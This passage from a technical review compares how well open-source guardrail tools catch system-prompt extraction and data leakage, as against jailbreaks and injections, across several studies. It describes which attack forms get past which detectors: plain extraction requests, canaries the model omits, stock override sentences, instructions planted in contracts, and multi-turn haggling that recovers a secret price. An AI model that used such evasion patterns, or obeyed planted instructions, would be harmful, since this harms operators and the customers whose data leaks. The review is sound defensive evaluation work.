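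Rebuff's judge also did worse on simple requests. With GPT-4o as the judge and a tuned threshold, it caught 86.8% of attacks and flagged 2.1% of harmless prompts. Most of the attacks it missed used only one technique: a plain request, padding or disguised spelling. At Rebuff's own threshold of 0.9, the judge caught 63.8% of attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 91.4% of attacks but flagged half of the harmless prompts, too many for a practical filter. Gakh and Bahsi also found that an attacker can manipulate the judge, even when it is the stronger model.

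So an operator who relies on pattern rules or a database of known injections should expect detection rates to differ between leakage attempts that contain an override and those that do not. The trained classifier did not show this difference, at least on these prompts.

#### Canaries that did not appear

Vigil's canary check caught no attacks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any attack class. Both tools put the canary at the front of the system prompt by default, but the assistant disclosed its instructions without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi think the model did not treat the canary as part of its instructions, but this is a guess from manual experiments.

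Rebuff's check was repaired by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to include the canary when someone asks for its instructions. The check then caught only 41% of plain requests, the simplest attempts, but up to 94% of the combined attacks, and about 72% on average. It is a bit odd for the check to rely on the model to report its own leak.

Vigil's remaining check, which compares the prompt with the response, did not work either. It assumes that an attack and its response differ more in meaning than an ordinary question and answer do. The scores for harmless prompts ranged so widely that no threshold was useful.

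#### How far the results carry

All 11,000 attacks were attempts to extract the system prompt, so the study cannot show whether the engines would have done better on jailbreaks. The prompts are also variations on a few handwritten examples. Even at the time, most of them failed against newer models. About 2% succeeded against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A filter that catches nearly all of these prompts may do worse against attacks that still work.

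The harmless prompts were ordinary requests to a document assistant, so the test does not measure how often a filter would block, say, a developer who asks how system prompts work.

### Stealing a secret compared with hijacking

Delaunay tested five decision models, which take a question and a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. A developer can use one as a guardrail by asking it whether a prompt is an attack. The five were Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B from Together AI, Nimble-9B from Bespoke Labs, and Clef-Flash-9B and Clef-27B from Cloudflare. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For comparison, Delaunay also prompted Google's Gemma4-8B, a general language model, and either read the probabilities for its first output token or had it write a short answer in JSON.

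Delaunay describes the five decision models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Open source normally also requires a suitable licence and often more than the weights. He also ran Gemma4-8B locally. None of the systems is a guardrail engine, so the results apply to an engine only if an operator connects one of these models to it as its classifier.

The test used 125 attacks from Tensor Trust (65 extraction and 60 hijacking) and 125 harmless prompts. Fifty of the harmless prompts were hard benign prompts, which are legitimate questions about security or programming that share words with attacks because they mention passwords, system prompts or overrides. All 250 prompts were 8 to 45 words long, so a model could not separate attacks from harmless prompts by length.

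All five decision models caught extraction more often than hijacking, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The gap was 25 percentage points for Nimble-9B and 20 for Tev1-4B, both significant at the 5% level in a standard test for the difference between two proportions. The other three gaps were under 10 points and not significant, and could easily be chance with so few attacks. Because all five models derive from the Qwen3.5 family and saw the same prompts, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

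Both Gemma4-8B set-ups showed differences in the opposite direction, of 10 and 11 points. These differences could also be due to chance, but they are a reason not to generalise from the decision models to every kind of detector.

The threshold also matters a lot. Delaunay counted a prompt as flagged if the model put the probability of an attack at 50% or more. In the first-token set-up, Gemma4-8B caught only 63.2% of attacks at that threshold, but its AUC was 0.996, the same as Tev1-4B's. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many of the missed attacks with few extra false alarms. Even Tev1-0.8B, which caught under 10% of attacks overall, had an AUC of 0.933. The AUC figures combine extraction and hijacking, so much of the gap between the two might disappear at a better threshold.

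Encouragingly, the only false positive was Tev1-0.8B flagging one of the 50 hard harmless prompts. The other systems raised no false alarms on the 125 harmless prompts, but according to Delaunay's confidence interval, their true false positive rates could still be as high as 2.9%. Clef-27B was clearly the best detector, but it took 828 milliseconds per prompt on his hardware, compared with 60 for Clef-Flash-9B.

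This is the most direct of the four comparisons between leakage and another attack, and it contradicts the claim for most of the models tested. However, it covers only one kind of leakage, in which a player tries to obtain an access code and usually has to ask for something that sounds secret. Other requests that could leak data, such as a customer asking for a delivery address, don't have to sound secret.

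### Exercise answers and a tutor's instructions

In Maiorano's study, the attacker is a student and the data to protect are solutions to programming exercises. Whether obtaining a solution is leakage is debatable, because the tutor's model could probably write many of the solutions itself. The attack therefore often resembles a jailbreak more than the theft of a stored record. The attacks he calls prompt exfiltration, which target the system prompt, are a better example of leakage.

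His own pipeline, which combines pattern rules with structural checks, did poorly on system prompt extraction. In English it caught 47.1% of these attempts, but it caught every attempt to override the instructions, change the tutor's role or get around a restriction on the format of its answers. This is the clearest result in favour of the claim. But the pipeline was also weak against two other kinds of attack, catching 48% of those spread over several turns and 40% of the obfuscated ones.

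The pipeline did much worse in Portuguese. It caught only about a quarter of all attacks, and none of the attempts to extract the system prompt, role changes or multi-turn attacks. Maiorano attributes this mainly to missing Portuguese patterns. He sorts the 30 patterns in the first layer into English jailbreaks, Portuguese equivalents and requests for exercise answers, with no separate group for system prompts, so it is not very surprising that the pipeline missed many attempts to extract one.

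These figures also rest on few prompts. The overall rates imply about 207 English and 162 Portuguese attacks across six families, so each family probably has a few dozen prompts per language. That is too few for the difference between 47% and 40% to mean much, but the difference between 47% and 100% is too large to dismiss.

NeMo Guardrails caught all 369 attacks, including every attempt to extract the system prompt. Maiorano ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, and the result may be due more to that model than to NeMo Guardrails itself. A team that runs the same rail with a small local model should not expect the same recall.

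The high false positive rate of 16.2% seems avoidable. With a more permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails missed 9 of the 369 attacks and flagged none of the 111 harmless queries. This is far better than the default, but Maiorano measured the settings on the same prompts, so choosing the best one relies on hindsight. He breaks down missed attacks by family only for his own pipeline, so it is unclear whether the nine were leakage attempts. The default setting was also slow and fairly expensive, at about 1.5 seconds per query and $12.50 per thousand queries, and the permissive setting added roughly 200 milliseconds per query.

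Prompt Guard 2 reached its 61.5% recall at a threshold of about 0.03. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall was 43.9% and it flagged no harmless queries. These figures also combine all six families, so they don't show how well it detects leakage in particular.

Finally, Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that had passed his pipeline to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so no student would have obtained a solution. His automated check looked for solution content, so the result is weaker evidence that the tutor also kept its instructions secret. Still, an attack that passes the input filter does not always cause a leak, so low recall there matters less when the model behind the filter refuses reliably.

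### The privacy category in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues compared specialised guardrails with general language models on detection rate, false positive rate, speed and cost. They declare no competing interests and are not guardrail vendors, which is unusual in this field. Their main test set, for incoming prompts, has 300 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones in each of 11 categories. A second set, for testing output filters, has 1,300 pairs of prompts and responses.

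In the first run, a small model from Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far ahead of the rest. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because a Mistral-based model had generated some of those prompts. After they had another model paraphrase the generated prompts, the Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Leakage probes written by a language model could similarly favour guardrails from the same family.

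The benchmark has no leakage probes. Its privacy category covers doxxing (publishing someone's personal details), surveillance, stalking and the disclosure of personal data. A typical prompt asks how to secretly read another person's browsing history, which is a request for help with spying on data the model does not hold. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, so the benchmark probably doesn't include a polite question about someone's delivery address.

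With that caveat, the safety classifiers show no general weakness on privacy. When checking prompts, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 4 each scored within two points of their own average across all harm categories. With 100 privacy prompts, differences of that size are noise. The products differed much more from each other. Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of the privacy prompts, while Qwen3Guard missed 7% in its strict mode, which counts texts it labels "controversial" as harmful.

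Some other systems caught a smaller share of privacy prompts than of harmful prompts overall. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46.2% of the privacy prompts and 74.1% of all harmful prompts. Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught none of the privacy prompts, but it caught only 18.3% of harmful prompts overall and would be a poor choice for most purposes.

Recall was somewhat higher on responses. Qwen3Guard caught 99% of the harmful privacy responses, and WildGuard, another open model, caught 97%. But these responses contain advice on how to invade someone's privacy. A reply that just states a customer's address contains no such advice, so the 99% doesn't measure how often Qwen3Guard would catch it.

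### Are jailbreaks and injections really easier?

The claim also depends on open-source guardrails being good at catching jailbreaks and injections. Waibl and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They tested several open detectors on about 19,000 prompts from four jailbreak datasets and 2,228 prompts from two injection datasets. Both totals include harmless prompts.

PIGuard was the best open detector of injections, with 92.1% recall and a 0.3% false positive rate. LLM Guard caught about 63% of them and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model about 58%, both with false positive rates of around 0.5% or less.

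On average, PIGuard caught 72.7% of jailbreaks, LLM Guard about 63% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 about 52%. They also flagged roughly 31% to 59% of the harmless prompts. Many of those were innocent requests in the form of a jailbreak, which Waibl and colleagues count as harmless because answering them would do no harm. An operator who wants to block every prompt in that form would consider many of these flags correct. Leakage detection fell short of even this modest recall on jailbreaks.

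### Comparisons that do not work

LLM Guard caught 99.9% of Gakh and Bahsi's prompt leaks but only about 63% of the injections used by Waibl and colleagues. This difference in recall could come from the prompts, the settings or the software versions, so it does not show that LLM Guard is much better at detecting leakage than injection. The leaks came from a handful of techniques that all ended in a request for the system prompt, while the injections came from two public collections by other authors. The harmless prompts must also have been very different, since LLM Guard flagged 12.7% of them in one study and about 0.5% in the other.

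The same problem affects comparisons between products. Rebuff scored 98.1% on prompt leaks, Clef-27B caught 91.7% of hijacking attempts, and NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-4.1, caught everything in a different test. These results don't show that Rebuff is better than Clef-27B or worse than NeMo Guardrails. Comparisons are informative only within one study that uses the same prompts and states the false positive rate, and even then the ranking can depend on the threshold.

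NVIDIA's older garak scan of a sample NeMo Guardrails bot also provides little evidence about leakage detection, because its leakage probes tested only for memorised books and articles. It is best read as an early demonstration that adding rails can reduce the number of successful probes.

The largest gap in the evidence is in the kinds of data tested. The four studies cover system prompts, an access code, exercise answers and requests for help invading privacy. None measures how often a guardrail stops a customer from reading another customer's record, an employee from reaching a restricted document, or an agent from sending files to an outside address. Nearly all the leakage results also come from checks on the prompt, with canaries as the main exception.

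## Why leakage requests are hard to tell from ordinary ones

Detectors can miss leakage attempts for at least four reasons. The first and best-supported is that the text of a request often does not show whether the person asking is allowed to have the data. A detector that sees only the text cannot settle such cases, though it is unclear what share of real attempts they make up. Second, trained detectors learn phrasing. The experimental evidence for this is good, but it comes from tests on injections and harmful requests. Third, labels and test suites clearly favour other harms, but nobody seems to have measured how many leaks detectors miss as a result. Fourth, a leak can be spread over several harmless-looking questions. This problem is plausible but has the weakest evidence, and researchers have mostly studied it in other kinds of misuse.

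In the measurements above, some detectors caught leakage attempts at least as often as other attacks. These reasons can explain only why the other detectors caught them less often.

### Permission is not in the text

Suppose two people send the furniture shop's assistant the same message, asking for the delivery address on an order. One is the customer who placed the order, and the other is a stranger who found the order number on a discarded box. The assistant should answer the customer and refuse the stranger.

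A text-only detector scores a message using only its words, so it gives the two identical messages the same score and flags both or neither. If many customers and many strangers send such requests, with the same wordings in the same proportions, the detector flags the same share of each group's messages. Its recall therefore equals its false positive rate, and to catch 90% of the strangers, the shop would have to block 90% of the customers.

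Changing the threshold moves the true-positive and false-positive rates together, and the AUC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the input does not show who is asking. An LLM judge may give different answers to the same text on different runs, but that variation is unrelated to who is asking.

Real leakage attempts are a mixture, and only some of them look exactly like ordinary requests. If *w* is the share that do, *f* is the detector's false positive rate on ordinary requests, and *r* is its recall on the remaining attempts, then

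overall recall = *w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *r*.

For example, a detector might catch 98% of recognisable leakage attempts and flag 1% of ordinary requests. If half of all attempts look ordinary and are flagged at the same 1% rate, its overall recall is 49.5%. A vendor who tested it only on recognisable attempts would report 98% recall.

#### The same question from four roles

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which whether a question should be answered depends on who is asking. They started from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and gave each database four roles. The top role can read everything, and the other three can read only some tables or columns. A program then labelled each question for each role, as permitted if the role can read all the data needed to answer it and as denied otherwise. For example,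 a user who can read a table of students but not its e-mail column may not ask for a student's e-mail address.

The dataset has about 55,000 labelled queries. The top role can read everything, so whenever the program denies a question from a lower role, it would permit the same question from the top role. Klisura and colleagues did not test a text-only detector, but one would be certain to fail on these questions because the label depends on the role as well as the text.

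Klisura and colleagues also tested models that received the missing facts, which are the user's role and the access policy. One language model turned the question into a database query, and another checked the query against both. Without worked examples in the prompt, the checkers achieved F1 scores for refusals between 0.82 and 0.88. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best score.) On BIRD, for example, GPT-4o-mini refused 94.7% of the forbidden requests, but 22.5% of its refusals were wrong. The role and the policy make the task possible, but language models still make a fair number of mistakes with them. Longer and more complex policies made every system in the study less reliable.

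*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes a simulation in which two language models exchanged messages, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. The holders shared the information with requesters who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with requesters who were not entitled to it.

#### Contextual integrity

The theory behind that simulation explains more generally why text is not enough to identify a leakage request. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects her doctor to receive her test results but would object if her employer received the same results.

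In a later article, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow with five parameters and argues that all five must have values before anyone can judge it. In the furniture shop, they would be:

- **Sender:** the shop.
- **Recipient:** whoever is asking.
- **Subject:** the customer who placed the order.
- **Information type:** a delivery address.
- **Transmission principle:** the terms on which the data may move, such as only to the account holder after a login.

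The message supplies the information type and, through the order number, the subject, but it does not establish the recipient. Someone can claim to be the customer, but that claim is also just text. Answering the same request is appropriate if the recipient is the customer but a breach if the recipient is a stranger.

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply the theory to language models. They argue that people decide what to keep private using information that is not in the text of a conversation, so no observer, human or computer, can make the same decision from the text alone. For example, a recogniser that looks for the format of a phone number matches both a private person's number, which is sensitive, and a company's, which is harmless.

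Contextual integrity covers personal information, so it is only an analogy for the theft of a system prompt or price list. Nissenbaum also explicitly does not treat data leakage as a privacy harm in itself, because a flow of information that fits its setting does no harm. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the theory, objects to papers on language models that reduce it to measuring how much "sensitive" data gets out.

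However, the identical-text argument doesn't depend on any theory of privacy, and it also applies to company data. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), a paper on building access control into language models, similarly concludes that access decisions have to use both the user's permissions and the knowledge the query calls for. *ControlNET* (2025), which proposes a firewall for retrieval systems, also argues that existing guardrails often fall short when users have different roles.

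#### Many leakage requests do look suspicious

Attackers often ask for things no ordinary user wants, which is the best objection to this argument. A customer buying a sofa has little reason to request the assistant's instructions word for word. This is probably why LLM Guard's injection scanner did so well on system prompts and Clef-27B did so well on access codes. In the formula above, *w* is close to zero for such attacks.

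People who want another customer's record may also reveal their intent by trying many order numbers or adding an elaborate story about why they need the address.

The objection holds for system prompts and for many attempts to steal secrets. It is much weaker for restricted documents and other people's records, which an attacker can often get by asking a plain question. The studies above also did not measure recall for these kinds of leak, so there is no good estimate of *w* for them.

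### Detectors learn phrasing

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text tend to accompany an attack. If most of the attacks in its training data share a few phrases, it can do well on similar data by learning those phrases. It may then miss attacks with the same purpose but different wording, including leakage requests.

#### Attacks on contract review

The clearest test of this difficulty involves contracts. Companies use language models to review contracts drafted by the other party, which could plant an instruction to the model among the clauses. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven open-weight prompt-injection detectors on such instructions in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*.

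To separate purpose from wording, researchers built 504 sentences by combining six purposes with seven contract topics and several phrasings. Five purposes were harmful, such as making the model report a false answer or omit something from its output. The sixth, asking the model to include an accurate extra fact, was harmless.

PIGuard flagged 60.7% of the sentences meant to suppress part of the review, and 21.4%, 7.1%, 1.8% and 0.0% of the sentences with the other four harmful purposes. The first version of Protect AI's classifier flagged 29 of the 280 harmful sentences in this comparison, and 28 of those were also meant to suppress part of the review.

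This pattern alone does not show that the detectors had learned phrases, because suppression might be an easy purpose to detect. Heimann and colleagues therefore had another language model write new attacks without showing it the originals. Most detectors did about as well as before, but PIGuard and the Protect AI classifier did far worse. Those two had probably learned particular phrases, but the explanation for the other detectors' results is less certain.

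Stock wording had a very large effect on nearly every detector whose scores had room to rise. When the researchers added a standard sentence about ignoring earlier instructions before an otherwise unchanged text, the average score of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model rose from 0.04 to 0.94. Meta designed the model to flag explicit overrides, so this is not exactly an error. But the model flagged the harmful instructions about as often as the harmless one, and PIGuard flagged them only 3.8 percentage points more often. A detector like this is of little use against a request that is suspicious only because of its purpose.

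#### The form of the input

The overall form of the text also affects detection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on injections hidden in the data that an agent's tools return. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of e-mails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which probably explains PIGuard's high score on BIPIA. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on the exact words did not help PIGuard detect them in a different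 kind of document.

Adding known leakage requests to a detector's training data probably won't fix it unless the examples also look like the messages, documents and tool outputs that the detector will check.

#### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

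These are accuracy figures, so they also include harmless prompts that the model correctly allowed. The public set had about 500 harmless prompts and the new one had only 10, so the two figures are hard to compare. But the gap remains without the harmless prompts. Young's overall results imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

The reason for the drop is less clear. Young suggests that the model had overfitted to public benchmarks or had been trained on them, though he acknowledges that he cannot prove the latter. The new prompts may also contain less evidence of an attack. In one of his examples, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks about access to a company database. Another prompt asks what protects a company against social engineering, which plenty of honest people ask. If a reader can't tell from the text whether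 such a request is an attack, the detector fails because it lacks information about the sender, as in the furniture shop, and phrasing has little to do with it.

The new set is also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points, and Young chose the styles of attack himself. Two models lost much less accuracy than the rest, with drops of 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 9.9 for the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, but their accuracy on the public prompts was already poor, at 56.2% and 60.9%.

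#### What would follow for leakage

None of these three studies tests leakage directly. Liu tested injections, as did Heimann and colleagues, and Young tested mostly jailbreaks and harmful requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) has a design that would settle the question more directly. It puts the same personal data into six kinds of request, so any difference in results comes from the wording. But it measures how often language models leak the data, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on guardrails.

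In Gakh and Bahsi's study, plain requests for a system prompt often got past pattern rules, but almost never past LLM Guard's classifier. Some of the classifier's success may come from a tendency to flag unfamiliar text. The same Protect AI classifier flagged 66.9% of harmless tool outputs on one of Liu's benchmarks and 60.6% of unaltered commercial contracts in one of Heimann and colleagues' two collections. But it flagged only 12.7% of the harmless prompts in Gakh and Bahsi's test, so over-flagging can't be the main explanation.

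Developers can also build detectors that depend less on phrasing. Horizon-Labs trained a detector on inputs resembling an agent's, and it caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in another agent benchmark at the same 1% false positive rate. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, although his search could find only exact copies. On contracts, however, the detector flagged 12% to 15% of clean documents and flagged harmful instructions slightly less often than the harmless one. Training on agent-like inputs helped on agent benchmarks, as one would expect if detectors learn the form of their inputs.

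General language models were far better than small classifiers at recognising purpose. When Heimann and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to look for planted instructions, it flagged the harmful ones 97.9 percentage points more often than the harmless one. Relying on phrasing therefore seems to be a weakness of small classifiers more than of detection in general.

### Labels and test suites favour other harms

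A guardrail model learns the categories its developers label. If no category covers leaks, the developers have no particular reason to collect examples of them, and buyers are less likely to see a score for leak detection.

Qwen3Guard is a useful example because its developers publish the definitions of its labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) lists nine labels: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and jailbreaks. The table compares their definitions with some of the data an application might leak.

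| Data that leaks | Closest label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's address | Personal information | How to tell whether the disclosure is authorised |
| An account password | Personal information | Other secrets, such as API keys, which the definition does not mention |
| A system prompt | Jailbreak, for prompts only | Requests that do not try to override anything, and every response |
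| An internal price list | None | Everything |
| A page from a novel in the training data | Copyright violation | Private text that the model has memorised |

The definition of personal information covers "unauthorized sharing or disclosure", which is close to the definition of a leak. But the classifier receives only a conversation and a set of instructions, with no record of who has authorised what. Even with an added label, it can only infer from the text whether a disclosure is authorised.

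For each category, the Qwen Team had a language model write training prompts around a list of keywords, which could encourage the trained model to rely on particular words. To counter this, they paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make a cake. The model learns from this pair that "make" is harmless and that the object matters. For the furniture shop's address request, the safe and unsafe prompts would be the same sentence, so the model could learn nothing from pairing them.

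Other guardrail models also concentrate on harmful content. *Opir* (2026) surveys earlier guardrails and lists six categories for the first Llama Guard, and 12 core categories and nine finer ones for NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0. It adds that IBM's Granite Guardian has checks for retrieval systems that detect made-up answers and answers the documents do not support. An accurate summary of a restricted document would pass these checks. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares six guardrail models by whether they cover safety risks, jailbreaks and jailbreaks of agents, but not leakage.

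#### A test tool with two benchmarks

Test suites have a similar bias. Red Hat's September 2026 guide to testing NeMo Guardrails uses EvalHub, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. EvalHub's add-on for NeMo Guardrails had two built-in benchmarks at the time, one for prompt injection and jailbreaks and one for toxicity and profanity.

The guide reports that a configuration based on pattern rules blocked 16.5% of the attacks in the injection benchmark, while one based on a trained classifier blocked 82.3%. A team that follows the guide will sensibly choose the classifier. But the team will have no score for leakage, and might assume that the better injection filter is also the better leakage filter.

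Operators can build their own benchmarks from any labelled dataset, but the format the guide describes has only a prompt column and a label column, so it cannot record who is asking. A benchmark for the furniture shop would have to list the same question twice, once labelled as allowed and once as blocked, and no text-only guardrail could get both right.

#### Operators can write their own rules

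There are two good objections to blaming the labels. One is that an operator doesn't always have to accept the developer's categories. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares guardrail models, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard lets users define their own risk categories, whereas Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard do not. (*Opir* describes the original Llama Guard as judging text against a policy in its prompt, so there may be more room for changes than *TRACE* suggests.)

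OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels text under whatever policy the operator supplies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used it with a custom prompt to look for injections in citizens' opinions, and an operator could write a rule about leaks in the same way. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a platform whose policies can change with each request, lists private data leakage among the field's main concerns, so developers are aware of the problem. EvalHub connects to garak, which has leakage probes.

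A classifier with no label for leakage, such as LLM Guard's, may still detect leakage attempts. A direct test of whether the omission matters would be to train the same model with and without leakage examples and compare the results. It is fair to blame labels and test suites for the shortage of leakage scores, but without such a test, their effect on recall is uncertain.

### Leaks spread over several questions

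Some leaks are spread across several messages. Suppose the furniture shop has given its assistant a confidential minimum price for a sofa. A customer makes a series of offers, and the assistant answers yes or no to each. Each offer is ordinary haggling, but if she always picks the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and nine answers are enough to find one price among 512.

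*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the general problem by distinguishing two kinds of harm in a series of messages. Harm is direct if one message achieves a harmful goal by itself. In other cases, the messages achieve a harmful goal only in combination. The paper traces guard models that check a single prompt to the direct-harm setting, where a monitor needs no context. It also notes that the pieces of a harmful combination can arrive over a long period and go to different tools or agents, so that no tool or agent receives all of them.

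Scoring each message separately does not help much. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary offers, independently of one another, it has about a 9% chance (1 − 0.99⁹) of flagging at least one of the customer's nine offers. It has the same chance of flagging someone who makes nine honest offers, so recall again equals the false positive rate, this time for whole conversations.

There is little direct evidence on how often attackers reconstruct confidential data from answers to harmless questions, or how often guardrails miss it. Maiorano's pipeline missed about half of the multi-turn attacks in English, but it was about as weak on requests for the system prompt. Young tested only single messages. None of these studies tested this kind of reconstruction.

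The main objection is that a monitor can keep track of earlier requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes one for cyberattacks that groups similar requests from different sessions. When a group accumulates enough suspicious evidence, the monitor passes it to a language model as a single case, so splitting up an attack doesn't guarantee that it goes undetected. But that model's instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate security work. The problem could be worse for a furniture shop, since most customers who make repeated offers just want a lower price.

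Many operators would try something simpler, such as giving the detector the whole conversation. Qwen3Guard already accepts earlier messages along with the latest one, but longer inputs can make detection worse for smaller classifiers. Heimann and colleagues found that the first Protect AI classifier flagged three of four conventionally worded attacks when given each one alone. When they inserted those three into contracts that the classifier had not previously flagged, it flagged only 2% of the resulting documents. PIGuard flagged all four attacks alone and 54% of the documents. Long conversations may dilute the evidence in the same way, although the researchers did not test chats.

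Detection can also come too late, because each answer reveals some information before the pattern is clear. In the haggling example, seven answers narrow the 512 possible prices to four. A monitor that needs seven messages to detect the pattern would flag the conversation after the customer had learned nearly everything she wanted.

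## Detecting an attempt from the prompt and the conversation

Input detectors range from lists of suspicious phrases to systems that follow a user's whole session. Those that analyse more of the input can recognise more kinds of leakage attempt, but they usually take longer to run or need more data. None of the detectors below checks who the user is, so none can stop an unauthorised user who asks for a customer's address in ordinary language. Most of the best scores come from tests that closely resemble the data used to build the detector.

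### Known wording and known attacks

The check that needs the least computation searches a message for suspicious phrases. Its main weakness, shown in Gakh and Bahsi's tests of Vigil and Rebuff, is that a plain request for the system prompt often contains no such phrases.

Similarity search is more flexible. The engine turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of stored attacks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

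similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

A guardrail can compare the embedding of a message with the embeddings of stored attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. It flags the message if its similarity to a stored attack exceeds a threshold, so it can catch a reworded attack whose meaning is close enough.

Similarity search requires someone to keep its stored examples up to date. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) compared four designs for filtering requests to Uber's customer-facing agents. Similarity search was the fastest, but it handled unfamiliar requests poorly, and every agent needed its own examples of allowed and forbidden messages. A hybrid that sent only the unclear messages to a language model was more accurate, but the team had to maintain two systems.

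*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a variant that compares a model's internal activations on a new prompt with its activations on stored examples. This avoids training a separate classifier, but an operator who uses a model through an API normally cannot access its activations.

### Trained classifiers

An operator can use a trained classifier's score in several ways. For example, the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives each prompt a verdict and a score for each category of harm, and its scope includes requests that violate privacy. The application can then block the prompt, log it, ask the user to clarify or pass it to a person. This choice is useful for leakage attempts, because a question about the assistant's guidelines may be better to log than to refuse.

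Nayan and colleagues tested two general-purpose classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and the one in LLM Guard, alongside their own detector, AdvGuard. They mixed queries from four attack tools into five collections of harmless prompts, such as maths problems and reading questions. The table shows the range of recall across the five collections.

| Source of the attacks | What it seeks | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
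|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | System prompt | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% | 91.1–100% |
| PLeak | System prompt | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% | 94.4–98.7% |
| LeakAgent | System prompt and other private data | 34.9–35.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 94.1–99.5% |
| PromptFuzz | Control of the model (injection) | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% | 93.3–99.9% |

The two general-purpose classifiers caught Zhang and colleagues' requests about as often as they caught injections, but missed many of the queries from PLeak and LeakAgent. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that open-source guardrails are weaker on leakage. However, the classifiers may have missed these queries more because of how the tools produce them than because of what they seek. PLeak and LeakAgent search for whatever wording works on a model, and that wording may be unlike anything in a classifier's training data. PromptFuzz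 alters existing attacks, so its queries probably keep more familiar wording. Separating these explanations would require using the same search method for both leakage and injection.

Some of the study's other figures are hard to believe. Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate on one collection of harmless instructions ranged from 3.9% to 12.5%, depending on which attacks were mixed in with them. A classifier that scores each message alone should not be affected by the other messages, and random sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

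In a separate test, LLM Guard caught 93.7% of jailbreaks and 94.3% of injections, again well above its recall on PLeak and LeakAgent. But in the same test, Prompt Guard 2 supposedly flagged 99% of harmless prompts and only 11% of jailbreaks, which looks like a labelling error. Swapping its answers would give 89% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

Classifiers also need retraining as an application changes. At Uber, a fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new agents, or when an existing agent's rules changed. If the furniture shop gives its assistant a new tool, the old training examples will not include ways to misuse it.

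### Judges that read a rule or a purpose

An LLM judge needs no training examples. The operator writes a rule in plain language and can change it the same day. The furniture shop's rule might cover requests for the assistant's instructions, for passwords and for internal prices.

The operator can also tell the judge what the application is for. Pal and colleagues use a language model to draft a list of the requests an agent should handle, based on the agent's code, tools and system prompt. The judge receives this list with each message and decides whether the message fits. A second check does the same for the agent's reply.

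The test used 2,180 messages for four kinds of agent, which handle office documents, workplace chat, banking and travel. The attacks include requests for a third party's data, bulk exports to outside addresses and attempts to get data by impersonating someone in authority. Few other tests cover these kinds of leakage. The results combine all the attacks, including direct injections and attempts to change account settings.

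The judge caught 92.6% of attacks when given only a general description of the agent, and at least 96.8% when given a list of allowed requests. The list helped much more with requests outside the agent's job. The judge caught 57.3% of those with the general description, 83.3% with the first list and 93.5% after one round of corrections. It wrongly blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages in all three cases.

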